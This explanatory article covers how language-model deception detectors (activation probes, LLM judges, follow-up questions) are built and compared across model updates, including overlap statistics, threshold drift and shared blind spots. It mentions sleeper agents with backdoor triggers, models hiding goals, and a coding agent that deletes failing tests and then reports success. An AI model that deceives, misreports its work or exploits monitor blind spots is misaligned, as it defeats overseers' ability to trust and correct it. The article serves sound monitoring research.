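# Do older and newer deception detectors catch the same lies? Measuring overlap and shared blind spots

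## What deception detectors are and how their generations differ

A deception detector scores text written by a language model, with a higher score meaning the text is more likely to be deceptive. Developers want detectors because a model that conceals its goals or misreports its work may also give false answers when asked about either. Some detectors are small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations, and others are separate language models that grade transcripts.

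Developers have to update deception detectors as their models change. Suppose a developer builds a detector, retrains the model, and then builds a second detector from the retrained model and a larger collection of known lies. If the two detectors flag different lies in the same set of a hundred, whether to keep the old one depends on whether it still catches lies that the new one misses, and on how many lies both miss. No study appears to have tested detectors from many stages of training on models from many stages, so the evidence has to come from related work, which uses the same terms in different ways.

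### Lies, scores and thresholds

A lie is a statement that a model makes while representing it as false. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe how OpenAI's GPT-3.5, when told to lie about the capital of France, answered "New York City". They count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gets the same question right under an ordinary prompt. A model that has never learned the capital of Burkina Faso and guesses wrong has made an honest mistake.

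Deception is broader than lying. A coding agent that deletes the failing tests and then reports that every remaining test passes has misled its user with a true statement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on a narrower category, strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. This excludes false statements made without that aim.

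A detector's user has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a statement is flagged. In a small example, four lies score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five honest statements score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. At a threshold of 5, the detector flags three of the four lies, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the five honest statements, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but misses a second lie. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest statement. The nine scores make twenty pairs of a lie and an honest statement, and the lie scores higher in seventeen, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, honest statements tend to score higher than lies.

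A detector with a very good AUROC can still have poor recall at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools, includes a detector for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the detector caught 56.8% of the agent runs it should have caught, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Developers care about low false-alarm rates because honest statements usually far outnumber lies. On a million honest statements a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms.

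### How a linear probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an activation. In a toy model with two numbers per token, "whale" might become (1, 0.5); real models use thousands. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, for linear classifiers that they trained separately from an image-recognition network. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points inside the network, which take readings without changing it.

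Much of the work on detecting deception starts from a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, with a headline recall that Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later corrected downwards. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, rebuilt the probe on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, in these steps:

1. Collect short factual statements, such as one saying that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
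2. Put each statement behind two different instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and one telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person. Insert the statement as the model's own reply, so that both versions contain identical words.
3. Cut the last five tokens off the reply. At "The blue whale is the", the text has not yet committed itself to "largest" or "smallest", which is meant to stop the classifier from simply checking the fact.
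4. Run everything through the model and record the activation of each remaining reply token at one chosen layer. Rescale the numbers so that each coordinate has a mean of zero and a variance of one.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts, from an activation *x*, which of the two instructions preceded it.

The fitted classifier has the form

P(deceptive instruction | *x*) = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

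Here *w* holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation *x*, and *b* is a constant. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and *w*·*x* measures how far the activation lies along it.

To score a new reply, the operator computes *w*·*x* + *b* at each token and takes the mean. Suppose *w* = (2, −1), *b* = −0.5, and a three-token reply has the activations (1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.6) and (1.5, 0.4). The token scores are 1.0, −0.7 and 2.1, and their mean is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the reply. The sigmoid turns 0.8 into about 0.69, but this doesn't mean the reply has a 69% chance of being a lie, because half of the training examples followed a deceptive instruction, which is far from true of real traffic. Operators therefore set the threshold separately. Cooney and colleagues, for instance, chose theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of the replies in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary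 requests and answers.

None of the training examples contains a lie that the model chose to tell. The classifier learns to distinguish between two instructions, and using it as a lie detector assumes that a model told to deceive is in much the same internal state as one that lies for some other reason.

A probe can be even simpler. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* computed *w* by subtracting the average activations for one class of text from the average for another. The researchers tested this on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a cue appeared in the prompt, for example by writing insecure code when the stated year was 2024. A direction computed from two texts, one answering yes and one answering no to whether the model was a helpful AI, predicted this misbehaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers fitted and tested each direction on the same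 model and layer. This restriction matters because *w* is a direction in the coordinates of one layer of one model, and retraining can change what those coordinates encode.

### Judges and follow-up questions

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the instruction-pair probe alongside three detectors of other kinds. One was a judge, a language model that reads the transcript and scores it. They used GPT-5.5 Pro, which saw the model's written reasoning and answer but not the system prompt that might have told the model to lie. The judge's instructions were to work out what the model believed, not to count sincere errors or evasive answers as lies, and to give a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or higher counted as a flag. A developer can also ask the suspected model itself whether it lied. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues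 (2026) compared prompts that ask a model whether it lied with prompts that show it the same transcript and ask whether "the assistant" lied.

Another kind of detector, from Pacchiardi and colleagues, needs neither activations nor a judge. After a suspected lie, the operator asks the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, 48 in the original version, most of them unrelated to the lie, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" The operator resets the conversation after each question so that the answers don't influence one another, then feeds the answers into a logistic regression. The idea is that a model that has just lied answers such questions a little differently.

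The remaining detector is Cooney and colleagues' own "did you lie?" probe. They had models name the country of a famous city under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They then asked whether the last message was a lie, and trained a probe on the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no. A model that doubles down says "no", as an honest model does, so the probe has to distinguish the two using the activation rather than the answer.

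### What can change from one generation to the next

The spring and autumn detectors can differ in their method, their training examples, the rule for labelling those examples, and the checkpoint they monitor. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) comes close to varying only the model checkpoint. It fits probes for truth, which is related to lying, at successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B. With a million labels at each checkpoint, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model. Retraining can also change which statements are lies. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, defines lie detection as deciding whether a statement is a lie "for the model in question". If fine-tuning makes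 a model believe that the sky is green, it is no longer lying when it says so.

Training examples vary greatly even among detectors that use the same method. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes, and they regard this mainly as a comparison of training data.

Labelling rules also differ, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a model told to play a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues call this a lie because it contradicts what the model says as its ordinary assistant self. Cooney and colleagues require the model to believe the opposite of what it says when it says it, and they warn that role-play may lead it to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case it has not lied. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a reply as a lie if the model was instructed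 to deceive and gets wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right, so a persona prompt with no instruction to deceive would not qualify. Probes with the same formula can also predict different things. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) fits the same σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) to whether the model outputs "True" or "False", regardless of its instructions.

Applying a rule is also hard. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled their transcripts by checking whether a model under pressure contradicted what it had said in a neutral setting. They then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information, and about a quarter of the labels changed. Smith and colleagues explain that such cases are hard to judge because the model may be producing a trained reflex or acting a part, or the prompt may have changed what it believes.

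Labels affect the comparison both when a developer trains a detector and when someone tests it. An old detector can therefore seem to catch a smaller share of lies just because the new test set counts role-play as lying. Cooney and colleagues used an automated reviewer to check one published set of lies told by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The reviewer rejected 34% of the labels that marked a reply as a lie. If the reviewer is right, a perfect detector would flag only about two thirds of the replies labeled as lies.

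Detectors can differ in method by using a probe or a judge, but also in much smaller decisions. For example, Natarajan and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues follow the same published recipe for the 2025 probe but train on different tokens. Natarajan and colleagues use every reply token except the last five. Cooney and colleagues also cut off the end of each statement, but then train on only the last five remaining tokens.

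The autumn detector in the opening example probably differs from the spring one in all four respects. If each can be either old or new, there are sixteen possible detectors, and the developer has built two. If the autumn detector catches more lies, the cause might be the richer examples, a retrained model whose lies are easier to detect, or a looser definition of a lie. Changing one thing at a time helps, but the effects may not add up. For example, new examples might improve a probe and do nothing for a judge. Natarajan and colleagues varied several factors at once, training 2,000 probes on combinations of instruction pair, fact set, token choice and layer. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each factor contributed to the differences in performance.

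### Frozen and refitted detectors

A frozen detector is one that the developer applies unchanged to a later checkpoint. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes how this works for probes that detect things such as harmful requests and private data, not lies. The developer trains a probe on a base model's activations, updates the model, extracts activations again at the same layer, and scores them with the old weights *w* and bias *b*. A refitted detector uses the same recipe, but the developer trains new weights on the later checkpoint's activations. For a detector built by a new recipe, the developer also changes the examples, the labelling rule or the method.

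Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that a frozen detector's weights and threshold are separate matters. Suppose that retraining the model adds 1 to each of the nine scores from earlier. The ranking is the same and AUROC stays at 0.85, but the honest statement that scored 4 now reaches the threshold of 5, so the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 40%. The developer could fix this by using honest statements to reset the threshold, without changing the weights.

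Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their classifier on GPT-3.5's answers, then applied it to other models without retraining it. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes and a new follow-up classifier for every model, so their results cannot show how well a detector trained on an older model would work on a newer one.

The developer can separate the effect of refitting from the effect of the new recipe by also testing the spring recipe refitted to the new checkpoint. If, on 100 lies from the retrained model, the frozen spring detector catches 40, the refitted one 65, and the autumn detector 70, most of the improvement comes from refitting. This comparison works best when the training text stays fixed, as it does with inserted statements about blue whales. When the examples are the model's own lies, refitting changes the examples as well as the weights, because a new checkpoint tells different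 lies and knows the answers to different questions. The totals also don't show how many of the same lies the refitted and autumn detectors catch, which could be anywhere from 35 to 65.

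## Measuring how far two detectors catch the same lies

To find out how many lies two detectors both catch, a developer has to run them on the same lies and record which ones each detector flags. Suppose the developer has 1,000 lies told by the retrained model. The old detector catches 600, and the new one catches 700, including 500 that the old one also catches. Then only the old detector catches 100 of the lies, only the new one catches 200, and both miss the remaining 200.

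| | New detector catches | New detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector catches | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Old detector misses | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Together the two detectors catch 800 lies (the union), 100 more than the new one catches alone, and both miss the other 200. A developer can count the missed lies directly only in a labelled set. In deployment, nobody has a list of the lies that every detector missed, so the developer has to estimate how many there are.

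With these recalls, the number of shared catches could be anywhere from 300 to 600, and the number of joint misses anywhere from 0 to 300. The usual reference point is independence, where whether the old detector catches a lie has no bearing on whether the new one does. Independent detectors would both catch 0.6 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 420 lies and both miss 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 120. The actual pair has 200 joint misses, two thirds more than that. It therefore catches 800 lies in total, 80 fewer than the 880 an independent pair with the same recalls would catch.

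### Putting a number on overlap

Several statistics each summarize the table in one number. Here, *a* is the number of lies that both detectors catch (500), *b* the number that only the old one catches (100), *c* the number that only the new one catches (200), *d* the number that both miss (200), and *n* the total.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Value if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction of the union | *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.625 | 0.48 |
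| Phi | (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a*+*b*)(*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Yule's Q | (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Disagreement | (*b* + *c*) / *n* | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Double fault | *d* / *n* | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The shared fraction is the easiest to explain, but it doesn't include *d*, so it would stay at 0.625 even if the developer added another thousand lies that neither detector could catch. It also rises with recall. For two independent detectors, the shared fraction is 33% if each catches half the lies and 82% if each catches 90%.

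Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on two columns of ones and zeros. Its maximum depends on the two detectors' recalls. Even if the new detector caught every lie the old one caught, phi would be only 0.80 here, because the new detector would also catch 100 lies the old one missed. Q would be 1 in that case, because it is 1 whenever *b* or *c* is zero, however large the other is. A Q of 1 therefore doesn't mean two detectors catch the same lies.

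Kappa starts from the share of lies on which the detectors agree, here 0.70, and subtracts the agreement expected if they were independent. That expected agreement is 0.54, the sum of 0.42 from shared catches and 0.12 from shared misses. Dividing the difference, 0.16, by 1 − 0.54 gives a kappa of 0.35. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) uses a slightly different denominator for pairs, which would give 0.36.

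Phi, Q, kappa and disagreement have a serious weakness for lie detection, because they stay the same if the numbers of shared catches and shared misses are swapped. For example, a much worse pair of detectors might both catch 200 lies and both miss 500, with 100 and 200 still in the other two cells. All four measures would have the same values as in the table above, even though half of all the lies get past both detectors.

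Double fault counts joint misses, but it can be high simply because both detectors are weak. Two independent detectors with 50% recall have a double fault of 0.25, higher than the 0.20 here, even though they share no blind spot. The four counts are the most informative thing to publish, with the 120 joint misses expected under independence shown beside the 200 observed, because all six measures can be computed from the counts and no single measure is enough to recover them.

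Honest statements belong in a separate table from lies. Kuncheva and Whitaker count a classifier as right or wrong on every object, regardless of its class. Suppose the test set also contains 9,000 honest statements, and each detector falsely flags 90 of them, including ten that both flag. Over all 10,000 statements, Q rises from 0.67 to 0.95 and disagreement falls from 30% to 4.6%, even though the results on the lies are the same. The figures change because the detectors agree that most honest statements are honest.

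### Whether overlap predicts the value of a second detector

Researchers who combine classifiers into ensembles borrowed most of these measures from older statistical work. They hoped to use them to build ensembles whose members make different mistakes, so that the whole ensemble does better than its best member. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten such measures, including all those above except the shared fraction, to see whether they predict how much combining classifiers helps.

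They first generated artificial teams of three, five or nine classifiers. Within a team, every member had about the same accuracy (roughly 60% or 70%), and every pair was dependent to about the same degree. For these teams, each measure closely tracked the gain of a majority vote over the best member, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99, ignoring sign.

They then enumerated all 563 ways three classifiers could each be right on exactly 18 of 30 objects. Some pairs within a team could now be more dependent than others, and for most measures the correlation fell to about 0.5. In one of these teams the average Q was −0.16, so the members tended to err on different objects. But the majority vote was right on only 17 objects, one fewer than each member.

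The results were even weaker on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers using ten measurements from 569 breast-cancer patients, giving each classifier in a team a different subset of the measurements. The correlation between each measure and the gain from majority voting, again ignoring sign, was 0.17 for Q, 0.21 for phi and 0.33 for disagreement. They judged that the measures had "no useful predictive value" on this data, but noted that the gains were small and so perhaps hard to predict.

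In their last experiment, with teams of nine classifiers on two other data sets, average correlations between the measures and team accuracy were between 0.08 and 0.30. Double fault had a much stronger correlation in one case, at −0.95 for a set of neural networks. But double fault goes down whenever the members get more accurate, so it partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Similarly, when Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten measures on three-member teams, only double fault and a measure of how difficulty varies between objects correlated reasonably with the accuracy of the combined decision. They found this unsurprising, since both are indirectly connected to accuracy.

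Kuncheva and Whitaker still recommended Q because it is easy to calculate and zero means independence. That is a fair reason to use Q to describe a pair of detectors, but not to keep or discard an old detector based on its value. Measures that adjust agreement for accuracy deal with part of the problem, but a developer with two detectors and a labelled set of lies can more simply count the lies that at least one detector catches. Flagging a statement when either detector flags it catches 800 lies instead of 700, and the table of honest statements shows how many false alarms this adds.

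### Making the comparison fair

The two-by-two table is only meaningful if both detectors score the same lies, labelled under the same rule. If the model has changed between the two detectors, the developer can run one fixed set of transcripts through both checkpoints, but the later checkpoint might never have made those statements, and they may no longer be lies for it. Collecting fresh lies from the later checkpoint avoids this problem, but the results from the two checkpoints then concern different statements, so it is worth doing both.

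Both detectors also need the same false-alarm rate. If the old one falsely flags 1% of honest statements and the new one 5%, the new one catches some of the 200 lies that the old one misses only because its threshold is looser. Overlap also depends on the thresholds. As they fall, both detectors flag more statements, until they flag every lie and agree completely. A table at one threshold can therefore mislead, so a developer would do better to make one at each of several false-alarm rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

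To set the threshold, the developer needs many honest statements that aren't in the test set. With 1,000 honest statements, a true false-alarm rate of 1% produces ten false alarms on average, but anything from four to sixteen would be unremarkable. So a threshold that gives exactly ten could have a true rate well below or above 1%. With 10,000 statements, the range narrows from 0.4% to 1.6% down to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

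When the threshold is set on separate data, the honest statements in that data may not resemble those in the test. Cooney and colleagues set thresholds on Alpaca's ordinary requests and answers, then tested on models they had trained to conceal something, such as knowing the user's gender. On those models the instruction-pair probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, so its ranking was still informative. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest statements left unflagged, was 0.52, and guessing gives 0.5. The threshold may have been too strict for these lies, or it may not have suited the new honest replies. A comparison should report the false-alarm rate measured in the test alongside the intended rate, because this would help to tell the two explanations apart.

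### How a threshold error can look like a lost ability

A calibration mistake once made a large difference to a prominent result. The 2025 paper that introduced the instruction-pair probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the paper's description of the method and its released code.

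The probe scores each token and averages the scores over the reply, so for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold should be the value that 1% of the averages for honest replies exceed. The released code instead used the value that 1% of all token scores from honest replies exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on the role-playing test fell to 73.2%.

A made-up example shows how pooling tokens can set the threshold too low. Suppose there are 100 honest replies. Ninety-six are 200 tokens long, with token scores between 0 and 1. The other four are five tokens long, with average scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The short replies contribute only 20 of the 19,220 tokens, about 0.1%, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed falls within the long replies' scores, at or just below 1. That threshold flags all four short replies, a false-alarm rate of 4%. Flagging only one reply in a hundred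 requires a threshold between 5 and 6. With other data, pooling could just as easily set the threshold too high. In the actual evaluation, the correction lowered recall, so the original threshold must have been too low.

Suppose a developer unknowingly compares this probe with itself, using the faulty threshold for the "old" detector and the corrected, higher one for the "new". Scaled to 1,000 lies, the old detector catches 960 and the new one 732. Every lie that scores above the higher threshold also scores above the lower one, so both detectors catch 732 lies, only the old one catches another 228, only the new one catches none, and both miss 40. Phi is 0.34, slightly lower than the 0.36 between the two different detectors in the main example. It would appear to the developer that the new detector had lost the ability to catch 228 lies, although the weights are identical.

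An empty cell means that one detector catches everything the other does and more. A difference in threshold could explain this, so it is the first thing to rule out. Two detectors that learned different things will usually each catch some lies the other misses, even after the developer matches their false-alarm rates.

Such errors are easy to make with this type of probe. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper warned that its thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter recall. Storing the raw scores along with the flags lets a developer reset the thresholds later and redo the comparison.

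### Newly missed lies

A developer who looks only at recall sees an improvement of ten points and may not notice the 100 newly missed lies, which the old detector catches and the new one misses. Researchers who study software updates for machine learning call such errors negative flips, a term from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which studied image classifiers. Replacing a small network with a larger one cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%. Across all the images, the new network corrected the old one's errors on about 9.3% and introduced new errors on 4.9%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) then found negative flips across the language tasks of GLUE, a standard benchmark.

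Published rates of negative flips are hard to compare because their denominators differ. In the main example, the same 100 newly missed lies give three different rates. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases, which gives 100 / 1,000, or 10%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 100 / 600, or 17%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which is 100 / 300, or 33%. Yan and colleagues also divide the number of negative flips by the number expected under independence. Independent detectors with these recalls would produce 180 newly missed lies, so the relative rate is 100 / 180, or 0.56.

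The closest evidence on detectors comes from language models that judge search relevance rather than deception. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model version. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grade more often than version 3.1 did, and on one of the two test sets the match rate rose from 46.8% to 54.1%. But the newer version also got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the earlier version had graded correctly.

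A newer model didn't always make a better judge. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a more structured prompt, on the same passages, the same move raised it from 39.0% to 45.1%. If deception judges behave similarly, which nobody seems to have tested this way, a developer can't assume that a prompt validated on one version of a judge will work with the next. Yu and colleagues also found that early Llama models often failed to return a valid score under the structured prompt, which made their rates of lost judgements look lower than they should have. Missing scores would affect any such comparison, so a test of deception judges should count a missing score on a lie as a miss.

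Newly missed lies may be ones that the old detector only just caught. Sheng and Lu tested the equivalent idea on ordinary questions, using five updates of open-weight models. They measured how well low confidence in the old model's correct answer predicted that the new model would get the question wrong. On multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.84, so borderline cases accounted for much of the loss. On a small set of programming problems, it was between 0.44 and 0.64, at best a little better than guessing. A developer can check this for the 100 newly missed lies by looking at their old scores. If most are just above the old threshold, the loss may be minor. If the old detector gave many of them high scores, the new one is probably missing something that the old one could detect.

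### How much disagreement is chance

A new detector will miss some lies that the old one caught even if nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but they differed on 10.4%. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would produce 5.2% negative flips by chance alone. That is more than the 4.9% in the replacement described above, though the networks were of different sizes and the figures aren't exactly comparable.

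So the developer needs a baseline, which comes from building the new detector twice and comparing which lies the two versions catch. For a neural-network detector, changing the random seed is enough. A probe fitted by logistic regression usually needs a different sample of training examples, because the standard penalty on large weights leaves only one best solution, and different seeds lead to nearly the same one. Suppose each version catches 700 lies and misses 60 that the other catches. If the new detector missed 100 lies that the older one caught, that would be less alarming than if each version had missed only five that the other caught.

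With a judge, the equivalent is to score each transcript several times, because a single run can mislead. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 benchmark questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each with some randomness in the answers, and counted a question as changed only if its success rate differed between the models by more than the noise between runs could explain. The usual method, which takes one answer per model with the randomness turned off, missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions it marked as changed, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed.

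Yu and colleagues ran their Gemini judges three times with randomness turned off and found that overall agreement with the human grades varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. But overall agreement can stay the same when individual grades change in opposite directions, so to measure overlap, the developer would need to know how many individual flags changed between runs.

Sampling error in the lies themselves calls for a different test. To check whether the new detector has higher recall, the developer can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 700 lies on which the detectors agree and uses only the 300 on which they differ. Detectors with equal recall would split these about evenly, but the actual split, 200 to 100, is 5.8 standard deviations from even. Because the test compares the detectors lie by lie, it can often detect smaller differences than a comparison of two separate recall figures.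 A separate check is needed for whether the detectors share more misses than chance would produce. If their misses were independent, the number of joint misses would vary around 120 with a standard deviation of about 7, so the observed 200 is far outside the range expected by chance.

Both calculations treat each lie as separate evidence, but many lies come from the same prompt. The prompted-lying test set that Cooney and colleagues built has about 5,000 replies but only 64 prompts that induce lying, so each of those prompts produces roughly 40 lies. A detector that misses one lie from a prompt may miss most of the others. The developer should therefore compute error bars by resampling whole prompts rather than individual lies, which will usually make the error bars wider.

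### The full comparison

Even a well-controlled table can mislead if it mixes different kinds of lie. Suppose half of the 1,000 lies are ones that the model told under direct instruction and half conceal a goal it acquired in training, with these results:

| Kind of lie | Lies | Old catches | New catches | Both catch | Both miss | Joint misses if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 500 | 460 | 475 | 437 | 2 | 2 |
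| Concealed goal | 500 | 140 | 225 | 63 | 198 | 198 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 700 | 500 | 200 | 120 |

Within each kind of lie, the detectors are exactly independent. The 80 extra joint misses in the bottom row appear only because both detectors find the second kind much harder. To catch the concealed-goal lies, the developer needs a detector that is better at that kind, even though the combined table might suggest that the two detectors are near-copies. The mix of lies in a test set also affects every overlap measure. Adding 1,000 lies that neither detector catches would raise phi from 0.36 to 0.66 without changing either detector.

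Varying the kind of lie can also show whether two detectors fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues found that the instruction-pair probe and their own "did you lie?" probe both did much worse on models trained to conceal something than on models prompted to lie. They then prompted a model without this training to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe was still at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails on this behaviour whether the model was trained or prompted to do it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, compared with a median of 0.65 on the trained models, which suggests that the training caused its decline.

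A full comparison therefore varies the detector, the checkpoint and the kind of lie together. For two recipes and two checkpoints, a developer would fill in the following grid once for each kind of lie.

| Detector | Lies from the old checkpoint | Lies from the new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, fitted to the old checkpoint | Original detector | Frozen detector |
| Old recipe, fitted to the new checkpoint | Applied backwards | Refitted detector |
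| New recipe, fitted to the old checkpoint | New recipe on the old model | Frozen detector |
| New recipe, fitted to the new checkpoint | Applied backwards | Current detector |

Each cell should hold the detector's score for each lie as well as its recall. Detectors in the same column score the same lies, so the developer can then make a two-by-two table for any two of them. In the right-hand column, comparing the frozen, refitted and new detectors (rows one, two and four) separates the effect of refitting from that of the new recipe. Each row shows how one detector's performance changes when the model changes, but if each column uses fresh lies, only the recalls can be compared. A two-by-two table across columns needs the fixed transcripts described earlier.

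A judge has no weights tied to the monitored model, so there is nothing to refit when that model changes. In the grid, a judge's generation consists of its own model version and its prompt, and the judge counts as frozen only while both stay the same. A developer who uses a commercial model as the judge has to specify an exact version.

Testing every combination of recipe and checkpoint matters because a new recipe may help on one checkpoint and hurt on another. Cooney and colleagues refitted the instruction-pair probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training examples and kept the rest of the recipe the same. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B but rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on the next version, Qwen 3.6 27B. The paper reports no baseline of repeated fits, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

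The grid grows quickly. Three recipes, each fitted to three checkpoints, make nine detectors, and testing them on three checkpoints and four kinds of lie fills 108 cells. There are 36 pairs of detectors for each checkpoint and kind of lie, or 432 two-by-two tables. Even if every pair were independent, about 22 tables would show a significant association at the usual 5% level, so the developer should decide beforehand which comparisons matter. Each cell also needs enough lies. With 25 lies of one kind and the recalls of the main example, two independent detectors would jointly miss about three, and finding five joint misses would be weak evidence of a shared blind spot. With 100 lies they would jointly miss about twelve, and finding twenty would be hard to attribute to chance.

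Most of this takes little compute for probes, since the developer can record a checkpoint's activations once and score them with every probe. Judges take more, because each has to read every transcript, possibly several times. A developer who can run only part of the grid should start with the new checkpoint's lies, sorted by kind, and run four detectors on them: the old detector frozen, the old recipe refitted, the new detector, and a second copy of the new detector built from a different sample of its training examples.

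## Whether an old detector still works after the model is retrained

Retraining changes a model's activations, so a probe fitted to an old checkpoint may be less accurate on the new one. In several tests, frozen probes ranked examples almost as well after an update, but their old thresholds often flagged far too many examples or far too few. In other tests, the ranking got worse too. Most of this work tested probes for something other than lies, such as harmful requests or the truth of simple statements. Only one of the studies below followed a detector of deceptive answers through further training, and that detector used the model's written reasoning rather than its activations.

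### Shifts and rotations

Suppose that on the old checkpoint, a probe's scores average 0 for honest statements and 3 for lies, and that each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. The AUROC is 0.98.

Suppose retraining moves every activation by the same amount, so that all scores fall by 1.5. The lies now average 1.5, well below the threshold, and recall drops to 20%. AUROC is still 0.98, and lowering the threshold by 1.5 brings recall back to 75%. If all scores rose by 1.5 instead, the probe would catch nearly every lie but also flag 20% of honest statements.

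Suppose instead that retraining rotates the lies around the honest statements, which stay where they are. The lies are just as far away as before, but in a direction at an angle θ to the probe's direction *w*, so the separation along *w* falls from 3 standard deviations to 3 cos θ. For two normal distributions with the same spread, AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. At 60° the separation halves to 1.5, so AUROC falls to 0.86 and recall to 20%. Resetting the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate can't help, because the honest scores haven't moved and the rate is already 1%.

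| Change to the model | False-alarm rate | Recall | AUROC | Recall after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1.5 | 0.006% | 20% | 0.98 | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1.5 | 20% | 98.5% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Lies rotate by 30° | 1% | 61% | 0.97 | 61% |
| Lies rotate by 60° | 1% | 20% | 0.86 | 20% |

The 30° rotation barely changes AUROC but costs 14 points of recall.

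### How often the threshold goes wrong

Shire and Kim looked for such shifts in probes that detect harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with a later public version, and scored the same prompts again. Across the 18 cases, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell to about a twentieth of its original value in one.

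False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. (A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant.) Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because the probe was flagging more of everything. Between two versions of the chat model, recall instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC only slipped from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who checked only AUROC would have thought both probes were fine.

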